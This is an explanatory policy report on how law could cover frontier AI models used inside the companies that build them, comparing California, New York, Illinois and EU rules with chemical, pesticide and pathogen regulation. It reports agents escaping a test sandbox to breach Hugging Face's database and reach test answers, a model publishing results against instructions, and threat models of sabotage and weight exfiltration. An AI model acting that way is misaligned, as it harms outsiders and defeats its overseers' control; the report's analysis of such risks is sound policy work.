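# Regulating AI models used inside the companies that build them: what other industries offer

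## What internal deployment is and which laws reach it now

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models also use them to write software, run experiments and help train the next model, often before any customer can buy them. Researchers call this internal deployment. Most AI safety law applies when a model is sold or released to the public, so a model kept in-house can do important work for months, or for its whole life, while its owner has few legal duties.

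Other industries have long had laws that apply to whoever holds or uses something, whether or not it is sold. These laws cover a laboratory that holds a dangerous pathogen, a utility that runs a reactor on its own site, and a bank that relies on models it built for itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research study, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in the rules on pathogens, new chemicals, pesticides, reactor research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices.

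The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. The developer is the company that trained the model.

### Training, testing, use and release

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and generating value. This requirement separates internal deployment from development, in which engineers build a tool that nobody yet relies on.

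Internal deployment needs to be distinguished from training, testing and release. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. Testing measures what the model can do and how it behaves. Internal deployment puts the model into use for the company's own staff, and release makes it available to customers or the public.

In practice, development and internal deployment overlap. Some engineers may use a model to write code while colleagues are still fine-tuning and testing it, and the model's work can feed directly back into its own development. Kwon and Casper point out that a company may gradually go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily, without any moment that a lawyer could call "deployment". This matters legally because laws often exempt research and testing, and a developer can describe much of its ordinary work with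 a new model as either.

### How an internal model differs from a sold one

The clearest difference between internal and commercial deployment is in the safeguards. A developer trains a commercial model to refuse harmful requests and puts filters around it. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies allow this because the users are employees they know and the unrestricted version is more useful for research.

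Internal systems also have wider permissions than a customer's chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers. An internal research system may read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, sometimes with little human attention to each step. Employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern the model's behaviour. Kwon and Casper note that an employee could cause such a system to do harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

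Internal models can also change faster than commercial ones. Companies release commercial models in distinct versions because customers want a product that behaves the same way from week to week. No one requires that consistency in-house, so staff can fine-tune a model on the company's own code, connect new tools to it, or split it into several variants that develop separately. An assessment made in January may no longer describe the model accurately by March.

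Finally, when a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders rely on what the company chooses to tell them.

It is hard to establish how far each difference holds at any given company. Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large gap in public information about internal deployments, and they say that no public evidence shows whether companies apply less scrutiny to these models. The comparison rests on a few disclosures and on reasoning about incentives, so it describes what internal use permits and does not show what every developer does.

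### How much companies use their own models

The available figures come from the companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold over six months, as the news site Transformer reported in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it started at 1% or less and may still be small.

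Neither number measures risk, and both are rough counts. Kwon and Casper cite an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. That is higher than the later figure, presumably because the two count different things. The numbers do support the view that AI is doing more of the companies' own development work. OpenAI had set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first.

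### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The main example of an unreleased AI model harming someone outside the company that built it dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Transformer, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and tools. The database contained answers to the test, among other things.

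*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report as assigning "the broadest confirmed role" to an internal-only research model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (copies of models working on their own) in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

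The order in which people found out about the attack matters for regulation. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out on 20 July, four days after that disclosure.

A second case came to light in the same week, after a much longer delay. OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. Transformer estimates that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the event. OpenAI has since returned the model to internal use, with safeguards that one of its safety researchers described as improved. No law had required the withdrawal,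 so the case also shows a company voluntarily accepting a disadvantage.

The breach is a slightly awkward argument for regulating internal deployment, although people often cite it as one, because the agents were taking a test rather than doing the company's work. On a strict reading of the four activities above, this was testing. A law that covered internal use but exempted testing might not have applied to the best-known case of harm to an outsider, which is a good reason to look closely at how the present laws distinguish the two.

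### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, and the three laws' provisions on internal use share most of their wording. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the chaptered text of California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives New York's amended text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the Illinois law, also known as SB 315.

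The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Such a company must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. Two of the required topics concern internal use:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally";
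- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The company must then follow its own framework and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If it fails to do either, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The risk may arise from "development, storage, use, or deployment", so the definition plainly covers a model that nobody has sold.

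The public gets much less information. Developers must publish a transparency report when they "deploy" a new model, and all three laws define deploying as making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. Developers therefore never have to publish a separate report on a model that only employees use.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
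|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, with a role for the state agency |
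| Registration of large developers | None | Yes, with renewal every two years | Yes, with annual renewal |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Highest penalty under the main provisions | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's law is the only one in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The summaries go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Transformer reports that a single AI science adviser there reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies objected.

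A developer risks a penalty if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about how it carries the framework out. Transformer therefore somewhat overstates the law's weakness when it calls oversight "strictly voluntary" and says the office can do little beyond writing to the attorney general. Still, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company becomes a "large" developer, and the law doesn't let the office order a company to stop using a model. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that the law sets no minimum quality for the safety practices a company must describe. This criticism seems stronger, because a company can easily comply with a framework that demands little.

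New York's legislature passed its bill in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power is the main difference from California's law, since the department could in principle specify what a summary of internal-use risk must contain. The department's new AI office must also agree before a developer departs from the three-month schedule, whereas a developer in California only has to give written notice. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Failing to file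 one carries a fine of $1,000 a day, according to the codified section in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026. The governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Act on the 6th according to the National Law Review (2026) and on the 7th according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Registration begins on 1 January 2027, and the framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later. The subsection on summaries of internal-use risk gives no start date, so on its face it applies from the day the Act takes effect. During 2027, a developer would therefore have to give Illinois a summary of any assessment it makes, even though Illinois would not yet require it to have a framework for making them.

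Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in the other two states. A developer must hire an outside auditor with competence in frontier-model safety. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor checks whether the company complied with its own framework and with the whole section of the Act that requires the framework. That section covers internal use. The audit does not assess whether the framework itself is any good.

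Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face breach "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" as an incident OpenAI had to report under any of the three laws, and their texts support him. All three define a "critical safety incident" in four ways. Two of the definitions require a death or a bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but it must also reach the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. A lawyer might argue that this definition applies because OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The lawyer would also have to show that the models did deceive the company, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

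### The European Union and models that nobody sells

The state laws at least mention internal use, but in the European Union it is disputed whether the AI Act covers it at all. The answer depends on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model itself, while an AI system is a working tool built from a model.

There is a fairly direct case that the EU AI Act covers AI systems used inside the companies that build them. The Act applies to providers who put a system "into service", and Kwon and Casper read Article 3(11) as including supply "for own use" in that phrase. But the Act's duties for the most capable AI, in effect since 2 August 2025, fall on providers of general-purpose *models*, and Article 2(1)(a) mentions models only in connection with "placing on the market". It is unclear whether a company can place a model on the market if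 it never sells it.

Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act often covers internal models. They rely on Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. It says that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Internal use nearly always involves building the model into a system, because staff have to give it tools, access and connections before it can do any work. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* is more guarded. It calls internal models "not obviously" within scope and offers at least four readings that could bring them in.

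In *Are You a GPAI Model Provider* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), the law firm Weil answers the same question with "Generally, no" and cites the same recital. Weil reads the Act as excluding a model used only internally if the model is not essential to providing a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in-house for work that is essential to what it supplies to outsiders or that affects people's rights in the EU.

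The two sides are closer than their headline answers suggest, and their disagreement is mainly about what counts as "essential". A developer whose model writes four-fifths of its code would have some trouble arguing that the model is not essential to the products that code supports, though it could reply that human engineers would do the same work more slowly. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

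Coverage may also depend on where the model is used. One of Apollo Research's readings covers a European or foreign developer that makes an internal system available for its own use *in the EU*. That reading does not apply if only staff in San Francisco use the model.

Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, and Article 2(6) exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that neither exemption should cover a model that is already speeding up commercial development. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach seems more likely to be exempt, at least if the model had not yet entered service.

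Much of this matters less for a model that will be released to customers. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. The duties apply throughout that lifecycle, including any in-house use before launch. The hard case is a model that a company means to keep for itself. OpenAI's internal-only research model was apparently one of these, and Andrš begins with it when she warns companies not to assume that models used only in-house are out of scope.

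Developers can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to meet their duties under the Act. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks across the whole lifecycle and to report serious incidents, even for a model they never release. But the Code requires a Model Report, the detailed document with evaluation results and a description of capabilities, only when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its processes.

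### Three gaps, and what has happened to them since January

In an analysis published in January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal bill, and found the same three weaknesses, to varying degrees, in all of them.

One gap was unclear scope, and it has hardly narrowed. Both state laws impose a duty that depends on "extensive" internal use, but neither defines the term. "Extensive" could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how far the company depends on the output. Illinois then copied the phrase into a third statute, again without a definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it is required to review only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "extensive". New York's rule-making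 power seems the most likely way to settle what the word means.

The paper's second criticism is that the laws require assessments at fixed points even though models keep changing. In its example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's capabilities may have changed substantially, but the company has no duty to disclose this if it classed each step as minor under criteria it wrote itself. Europe's Code is better on paper because it ties new assessments to events, such as access to additional tools or more computing power at the time of use. However, the provider still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, meaning its argument that the model is safe enough. Since January, American law has added one more fixed assessment, the annual Illinois audit. New York's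 control over the reporting schedule will stop developers from extending the reporting interval from three months to twelve on their own authority, but neither measure requires a new assessment when the model changes.

The last gap is regulators' lack of information, which Kwon and Casper describe as a circular problem. To demand documents, an official must first know that a company has a model that the law covers. For an internal model, the company holds the information needed to establish this, such as the model's computing power, capabilities and use. Registration in New York partly helps by identifying the companies, and Illinois has now added its own register, but neither register lists the models. The quarterly summaries do cover internal models, but Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either state law for checking them against the underlying data.

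Illinois has changed most in this area. Its law, like California's, protects employees who report dangers. New York's does not, according to Kwon and Casper. From 2028, an outside auditor with technical expertise will be able to read the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to do this on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The agency and the attorney general will receive a redacted version of the auditor's report. Neither the Illinois law nor California's gives officials the power to examine an internal model themselves.

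## How to tell whether another industry is a fair comparison

Much product-safety law relies on testing before sale. A carmaker crashes its new car into a barrier and a toy company checks that small parts won't choke a child, and only then does the public get the product. In an essay of January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that this order suits products whose main danger is to the consumer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never bought or used it, and METR described three ways this could happen before release:

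- Someone could steal the model and misuse it.
- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers, possibly even during training.

Testing a model just before release does little about any of these. METR still considered such testing probably necessary, and it wanted developers to at least test for dangerous capabilities before many employees use a model. Its argument is somewhat more credible because METR had itself concentrated on testing before release. In 2025 the argument rested on reasoning about what could happen, but the Hugging Face breach has since provided a real case.

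*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had already called for government intervention throughout a model's life and raised the possibility of licensing development as well as deployment.

A car's crash test and an aircraft's test flight differ in whom they put at risk. The crash test takes place on a closed site and protects the people who will later ride in the car, so it is needed only if the car will be sold. When a manufacturer flies a new aircraft, it could kill people under the flight path who aren't its customers and never agreed to the risk. American law therefore applies before the first flight. As Stix and colleagues explain, the manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, must tell the agency where it will fly, and may not fly over densely populated areas. A company that runs an unreleased AI model with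 a route to the internet is in roughly the same position as the aircraft manufacturer.

### Six questions

The car and aircraft examples suggest two questions about any regime: does the law apply before sale, and does the activity endanger outsiders? The answers can differ. Regulators control drug trials long before a drug goes on sale, yet the danger falls mainly on the patients who volunteer. Drug law may therefore be a good guide to granting permission in stages but a poor one to protecting people who never agreed to take part.

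A fair comparison should involve something that the holder must keep contained and that is hard to get back once it escapes. METR distinguishes between using a model and having it. A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and the company can't recall it.

One test is how fast the other industry's hazard changes. Staff can alter an internal AI model every day, so a rule built around a finished product will soon be out of date. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, concludes that slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to look for techniques, and that financial markets, where a firm can lose millions in seconds, are a better one. This seems right for approval timetables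 but too sweeping as a general rule. For example, a restriction on who may handle dangerous material can work equally well in a slow-changing industry or a fast-changing one.

One test is whether anyone can measure the risk. Aviation experts agreed on an acceptable failure rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with AI used in emergency response, collision avoidance and urgent medical triage, where society has no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. AI systems that do research inside a company presumably lack both too. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), there is also less agreement about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints (the outcomes drug trials measure) or airworthiness standards.

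The last question is whether an outsider can see the activity and stop it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no signs outsiders can observe. Seeing the activity is also of limited use without the power to order a stop, which California's emergency office lacks.

### A toy and a virus

Toy safety is plainly a poor comparison for internal deployment, and a laboratory that holds a dangerous virus is a much better one.

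| | Children's toy | Laboratory holding a dangerous virus | Frontier model in internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law apply before sale? | Little; it is mainly about toys on the market | Yes, from the moment of possession | Partly; disputed in the EU |
| Does the activity endanger outsiders? | Hardly; the danger is to the child who plays with the toy | Yes | Yes |
| Can the holder contain the hazard? | Little need before sale; a recall can retrieve many toys afterwards | Usually, but an escape may be impossible to reverse | Uncertain; agents have already escaped from a test environment |
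| How fast does the hazard change? | Slowly | Slowly, unless researchers modify the virus | Sometimes daily |
| Can anyone measure the risk? | Yes, often with simple physical tests | Partly | No agreed measure |
| Can an outsider see the activity and stop it? | Yes; anyone can buy a toy and test it | Yes, if the laboratory has registered | Barely |

Toy regulation is easy for reasons that don't apply to internal AI. Toys are sold as finished objects, so an inspector can buy one and measure it. A hazardous prototype in a toymaker's design studio poses little risk to anyone outside, so regulation can safely start when the toy goes on sale.

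Some viruses are dangerous just to possess. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it may possess certain agents, such as Ebola virus, whatever it plans to do with them. METR makes the same comparison, noting that society requires strong security from pathogen researchers and nuclear developers long before anyone deploys their work. It wants the same for developers of the most powerful AI.

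Virus laboratories are most comparable to AI companies in the harm they could do to outsiders and the difficulty of undoing an escape. A virus can multiply from a tiny sample, and one stolen copy of a model's weights can be copied a thousand times. The comparison is weaker on speed and visibility, because AI models can change within a week and are harder to inspect, whereas a virus in a freezer stays the same and an inspector can check the freezer's contents against an inventory.

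Industries also differ in how much containment limits their work, which the six questions don't quite capture. Scientists can learn a lot from a virus while keeping it sealed off. A model that writes a company's software needs access to code, computers and other tools, so a developer that isolated it completely would lose much of the benefit. An AI company therefore has a stronger motive than a virus laboratory to relax containment. Virus laboratories seem a good guide to rules on holding a model, but a weaker guide to rules on using it.

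### How Apollo Research chose its industries

The most direct search for precedents is the Apollo Research study of April 2025, in which Stix and colleagues reviewed seven industries. They kept those where an accident could do great harm, spread widely and fairly quickly, and be hard to remedy, because they expected the worst AI accidents to have the same features. Within that group, they looked for cases where people may use a new product before its release under a regulator's oversight. This left the American rules for pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, and new pesticides.

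The study put experimental aircraft and test reactors in an appendix, on the grounds that accidents with them are usually "more localized" than the release of a toxic chemical into the air and water. It gives no separate account of new drugs and medical devices, though both were among the seven cases.

The criteria are sensible, but they limit what the study can prove. The researchers picked cases partly because governments oversaw use of the product before its release, so they were bound to find such oversight, which is one of the study's main findings. The study shows that governments can regulate use before sale and that they tend to do it in similar ways, with permits that depend on evidence of safety and restrict what the holder may do. It can't show how common this is across industry. The researchers also judged likeness by impression rather than by scoring it.

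The largest omission is finance, which was not among the seven. It was probably left out because the study looked for products on their way to release, and banks don't release their in-house risk models. Those models are still very close to the AI case, because the banks use them and never sell them.

A different method puts finance near the top. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, complained that researchers had largely chosen case studies by intuition, and they searched all American federal agencies instead. They scored each agency on five measures:

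- how many restrictions its rules contain;
- what share of its staff hold doctorates;
- how heavily it has fined the largest companies;
- how often its rules mention risk assessment;
- how often its rules mention the assessment of uncertainty.

The Environmental Protection Agency came first in the table by a wide margin, which supports Apollo's choice of chemicals and pesticides, since that agency regulates both. The next five were all financial regulators, led by the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

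These rankings are rough, and the researchers offer them only as suggestions for further study. Three of the five measures come from counting words in regulations. On that basis, the Food and Drug Administration's most relevant rule is the one on food labelling. The researchers also tried to score attention to rare but catastrophic events, arguably what matters most for AI, but dropped the measure because they could not get valid results. They left out the Department of Health and Human Services, saying its high score came mostly from work other than regulation. That department runs the pathogen register, so the researchers missed one of Apollo's three main cases, just as Apollo missed the banks.

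Other surveys chose different industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), a British research body, looked at medicines, financial services and climate policy, while *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) covers nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. The lists differ because each author worries about a different feature of AI. AI Frontiers explicitly matches one field to each feature: finance for speed, cybersecurity for deliberate attackers, corporate risk management for the breadth of the risks, and environmental assessment for harm to society.

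### The case against borrowing

Some critics think such comparisons mislead more than they help. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects their objections to the most popular one, the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose and has uses across the economy. They add that software is intangible, hard to detect and develops quickly, that private companies lead the work, and that nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

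The point that AI models are general-purpose has less force against rules for internal deployment. A developer knows who its employees are and roughly what they use a model for, mostly code and research. It knows much less about its millions of customers. But a model that employees use to fix software still has its other abilities, such as breaking into other people's software.

A more serious objection is that AI has no settled safety measures to write into law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that detailed rules may be preferable where adequate measures exist and policymakers can turn them into requirements, and it notes that American nuclear regulation largely began with such rules. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of the risk metrics used in banking and nuclear power. Banks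 have "value at risk", an estimate of how much they could lose over a given period, and nuclear engineers have "core damage frequency", an estimate of how often a reactor's core would suffer serious damage. The essay concludes that AI needs fixed rules less than it needs flexible oversight by officials who use their judgement. That is reasonable, but an official without an independent metric may end up using the company's.

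The same essay raises a doubt about its own method, since a regime may exist because of political history rather than because it works well. Nuclear accidents frighten people, for example, and the essay suggests that, on costs and benefits alone, nuclear power is arguably over-regulated compared with other industries. This objection is the hardest to answer, because a lack of disasters can mean either that a rule prevented them or that nobody needed the rule.

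These objections are much stronger against copying a whole regime than against borrowing one function from it, such as registering who holds something dangerous or requiring them to report accidents. Few scholars propose copying a whole regime. Many of those who discuss an international AI agency in the 43 works Hatz reviewed reject replicating any single institution, and several would combine functions from different ones. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a similar conclusion by the researcher Vermeer, who found partial lessons in the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but no complete template. Hatz adds that a comparison can be useful when it fails, because it shows what would not work for AI. However, her review included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case, so it leans towards people who find the comparison useful.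 It shows how scholars use the analogy but offers little evidence on whether a borrowed rule would succeed.

Taking functions one at a time makes it easier to see which objections apply. AI lacks an agreed way to measure failure, which is an obstacle to a legal limit on the failure rate but not to a register of models. AI's variety of uses makes it hard to approve every use in advance, but companies could still be required to report that a model has escaped from a test environment. As for political history, anyone who proposes to borrow a function should be able to name the failure it prevents and point to evidence that it has done so, not just to the age of the regime it comes from.

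Borrowing one function from another industry is risky because the borrower may copy its name but leave out the parts that made it work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety frameworks, following industries that have used them for decades. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that safety cases meant to show that an AI model is aligned (that it pursues the goals its developers intend) differ significantly from established practice in those industries. Accident reporting could have the same problem. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal to improve the EU AI Act's incident reports by following aviation, where the important principles are to separate reporting from legal liability and to have independent bodies investigate. A law that copied aviation's reporting form without these principles would give companies a new reason not to report incidents.

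## Deciding when research becomes regulated use: chemicals, pesticides and laboratory tests

A rule for internal AI use needs a trigger, the event or threshold at which a legal duty begins. Release is a convenient trigger because it is public and has a date. Internal use is not public, has no set date, and grows out of research, which most legislators want to leave fairly free. The same problem has arisen in American chemical and pesticide law since the 1970s, because companies have to make and try out a new substance before anyone knows how dangerous it is.

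### Research on new chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act applies well before sale. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Premanufacture Notification*) require a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a chemical for commercial purposes if the chemical is not on the national inventory. "Commercial purposes" means seeking an immediate or eventual commercial advantage for the manufacturer. A related reporting rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) explicitly includes the manufacturer's own use of the chemical, for example in product research. Under a similar definition, an AI model used to write code for its owner would count from its first day of use.

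The rules treat research differently depending on who does it and why. Universities, government laboratories and independent non-profit institutes don't have to notify the EPA at all, unless their research has an eventual commercial purpose. A company that is developing a product gets a conditional exemption. It doesn't have to apply or wait for an answer, but it must meet three conditions:

- It makes the chemical only in small quantities and solely for research and development.
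- It warns the people who work with the chemical, including researchers it supplies elsewhere, of any health risk it has reason to suspect.
- A "technically qualified individual", someone with the training or experience to understand the risks, uses the chemical or directly supervises its use.

An AI company's experiments would nearly always need the conditional exemption, since the company hopes to profit from them eventually.

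The regulation defines "small quantities" as no more than the research reasonably needs, and the EPA has deliberately not given a figure. Its guidance bulletin *Exemptions for Research and Development and Test Marketing* (1986) lists three amounts that might qualify: a pound of dye additive, 500 pounds of resin, and 80,000 barrels of crude shale oil from a pilot plant, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools. An AI developer could similarly argue, and might well be right, that a realistic test of a model's research ability needs thousands of agents and most of the company's code.

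To assess risk, the company only has to review information it already has, such as reports of bad reactions in exposed people, warnings from suppliers, and data on health and environmental effects. The exemption does not require new toxicity tests, so a company that knows little about its chemical has little to warn people about. It can warn them through container labels, notices on the wall or letters. If it sends the chemical outside the company, it must warn the recipients in writing and tell them to use it only for research.

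Even the review is unnecessary if all the work takes place in laboratories that follow prudent practices for substances of unknown toxicity. The regulation describes such a laboratory as a contained facility that uses fairly small amounts, in vessels one person can easily handle, and produces nothing for sale. This approach suits AI fairly well, since a developer that doesn't yet know what its model can do could have lighter duties for as long as it keeps the model sealed off. But the developer may wrongly believe the model is sealed off, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

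A company loses the exemption if it uses any of the chemical commercially for something other than research, with a few exceptions. The EPA allows research in a full-scale commercial plant or with consumer panels if a qualified person supervises it. Companies may also sell finished articles made during genuine research, and the 1986 bulletin gives dyed carpets and painted cars as examples. A carmaker can therefore sell a car on which it tested a new paint, but not the leftover paint.

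The same exception would be a large loophole for AI. A developer could have a model write software, call that a test, and then ship the software. Few companies would paint thousands of cars just to avoid filing a notice, whereas code is the main thing an AI company wants from using its models internally.

Because companies don't apply for the research exemption, the EPA may not know who is using it, and relies on being able to ask questions later. EPA's *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA* puts the burden of proof entirely on whoever claims the exemption, and describes legitimate research as generally consisting of specific, monitored tests within a planned programme. Companies must keep their records for five years, according to FindLaw's *Recordkeeping*, and the bulletin adds that anyone making more than 100 kilograms a year must record the volume and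 what became of it. An AI regulator could ask for similar records without much extra work, because computers log most of what a model does, but it would still need a reason to look at them.

### Trying a chemical on customers

Research asks how a chemical performs. A company that wants to find out whether customers will buy it is doing test marketing, for which it needs the EPA's permission in advance. The application should state:

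- the maximum quantity the company will make;
- the maximum number of people who may receive the chemical;
- the maximum number who may be exposed to it, with the duration and route of exposure;
- how long the test will last, and how it differs from both research and full production.

The company must show that the test won't present an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The EPA decides within 45 days, publishes its reasons and can add restrictions.

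This pattern suits a limited internal roll-out of an AI model better than the research exemption does. A developer could, for example, ask permission for 200 engineers and 500 agents to use a named model for three months, only for coding. Someone could check afterwards whether the developer kept to each limit.

Several companies applied to the EPA for a test marketing exemption and filed the ordinary notice for the same chemical at the same time. The agency suspected they were trying to get a 45-day review instead of a 90-day one. EPA's *Test Marketing Exemption (TME) for New Chemical Review under TSCA* warns that the agency will deny an application if it finds no genuine test marketing. Under the same guidance, a company can make one batch for both research and test marketing, as long as its records show how much of the batch is for each. A developer that runs one model for both experiments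 and daily work could similarly split its logs by use.

Chemical law uses a numerical threshold elsewhere. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) exempts chemicals from the ordinary notice if companies make 10,000 kilograms or less a year. Pesticide law has a similar threshold for experiments, measured in acres.

### Pesticide trials on ten acres

The EPA generally requires an experimental use permit before anyone tests an unregistered pesticide, or a registered one for a new use. It presumes that laboratory and greenhouse tests are exempt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the presumption also covers outdoor trials on up to 10 acres of land (about four hectares) or one surface acre of water for each pest. FindLaw shows the same wording in January 2025.

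The presumption has conditions besides a small field. The tester must destroy any food crops or feed them only to experimental animals, unless regulators have already dealt with the residues. Nobody may drink the treated water, swim in it or irrigate with it. The tester must also not expect any benefit in pest control, so someone who sprays nine acres partly to save the harvest can't rely on the presumption.

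The condition about benefit is probably the most useful part of these rules for AI. A company that tests a model on real engineering problems usually hopes to keep the code. Under a similar condition, it would have to throw the code away or give up the exemption. Inspectors could check fairly easily whether the code had reached the company's products, but not whether an engineer had read the model's solution and then written something similar.

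The acreage limit applies to the cumulative total, so a company can't avoid it by spraying ten separate fields of nine acres each. However, according to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, a company may use 10 acres for each pest if it tests against them at different times, but only 10 acres in all if it tests against them together. An AI developer could try something similar by treating coding, data analysis and security work as three separate trials of the same model.

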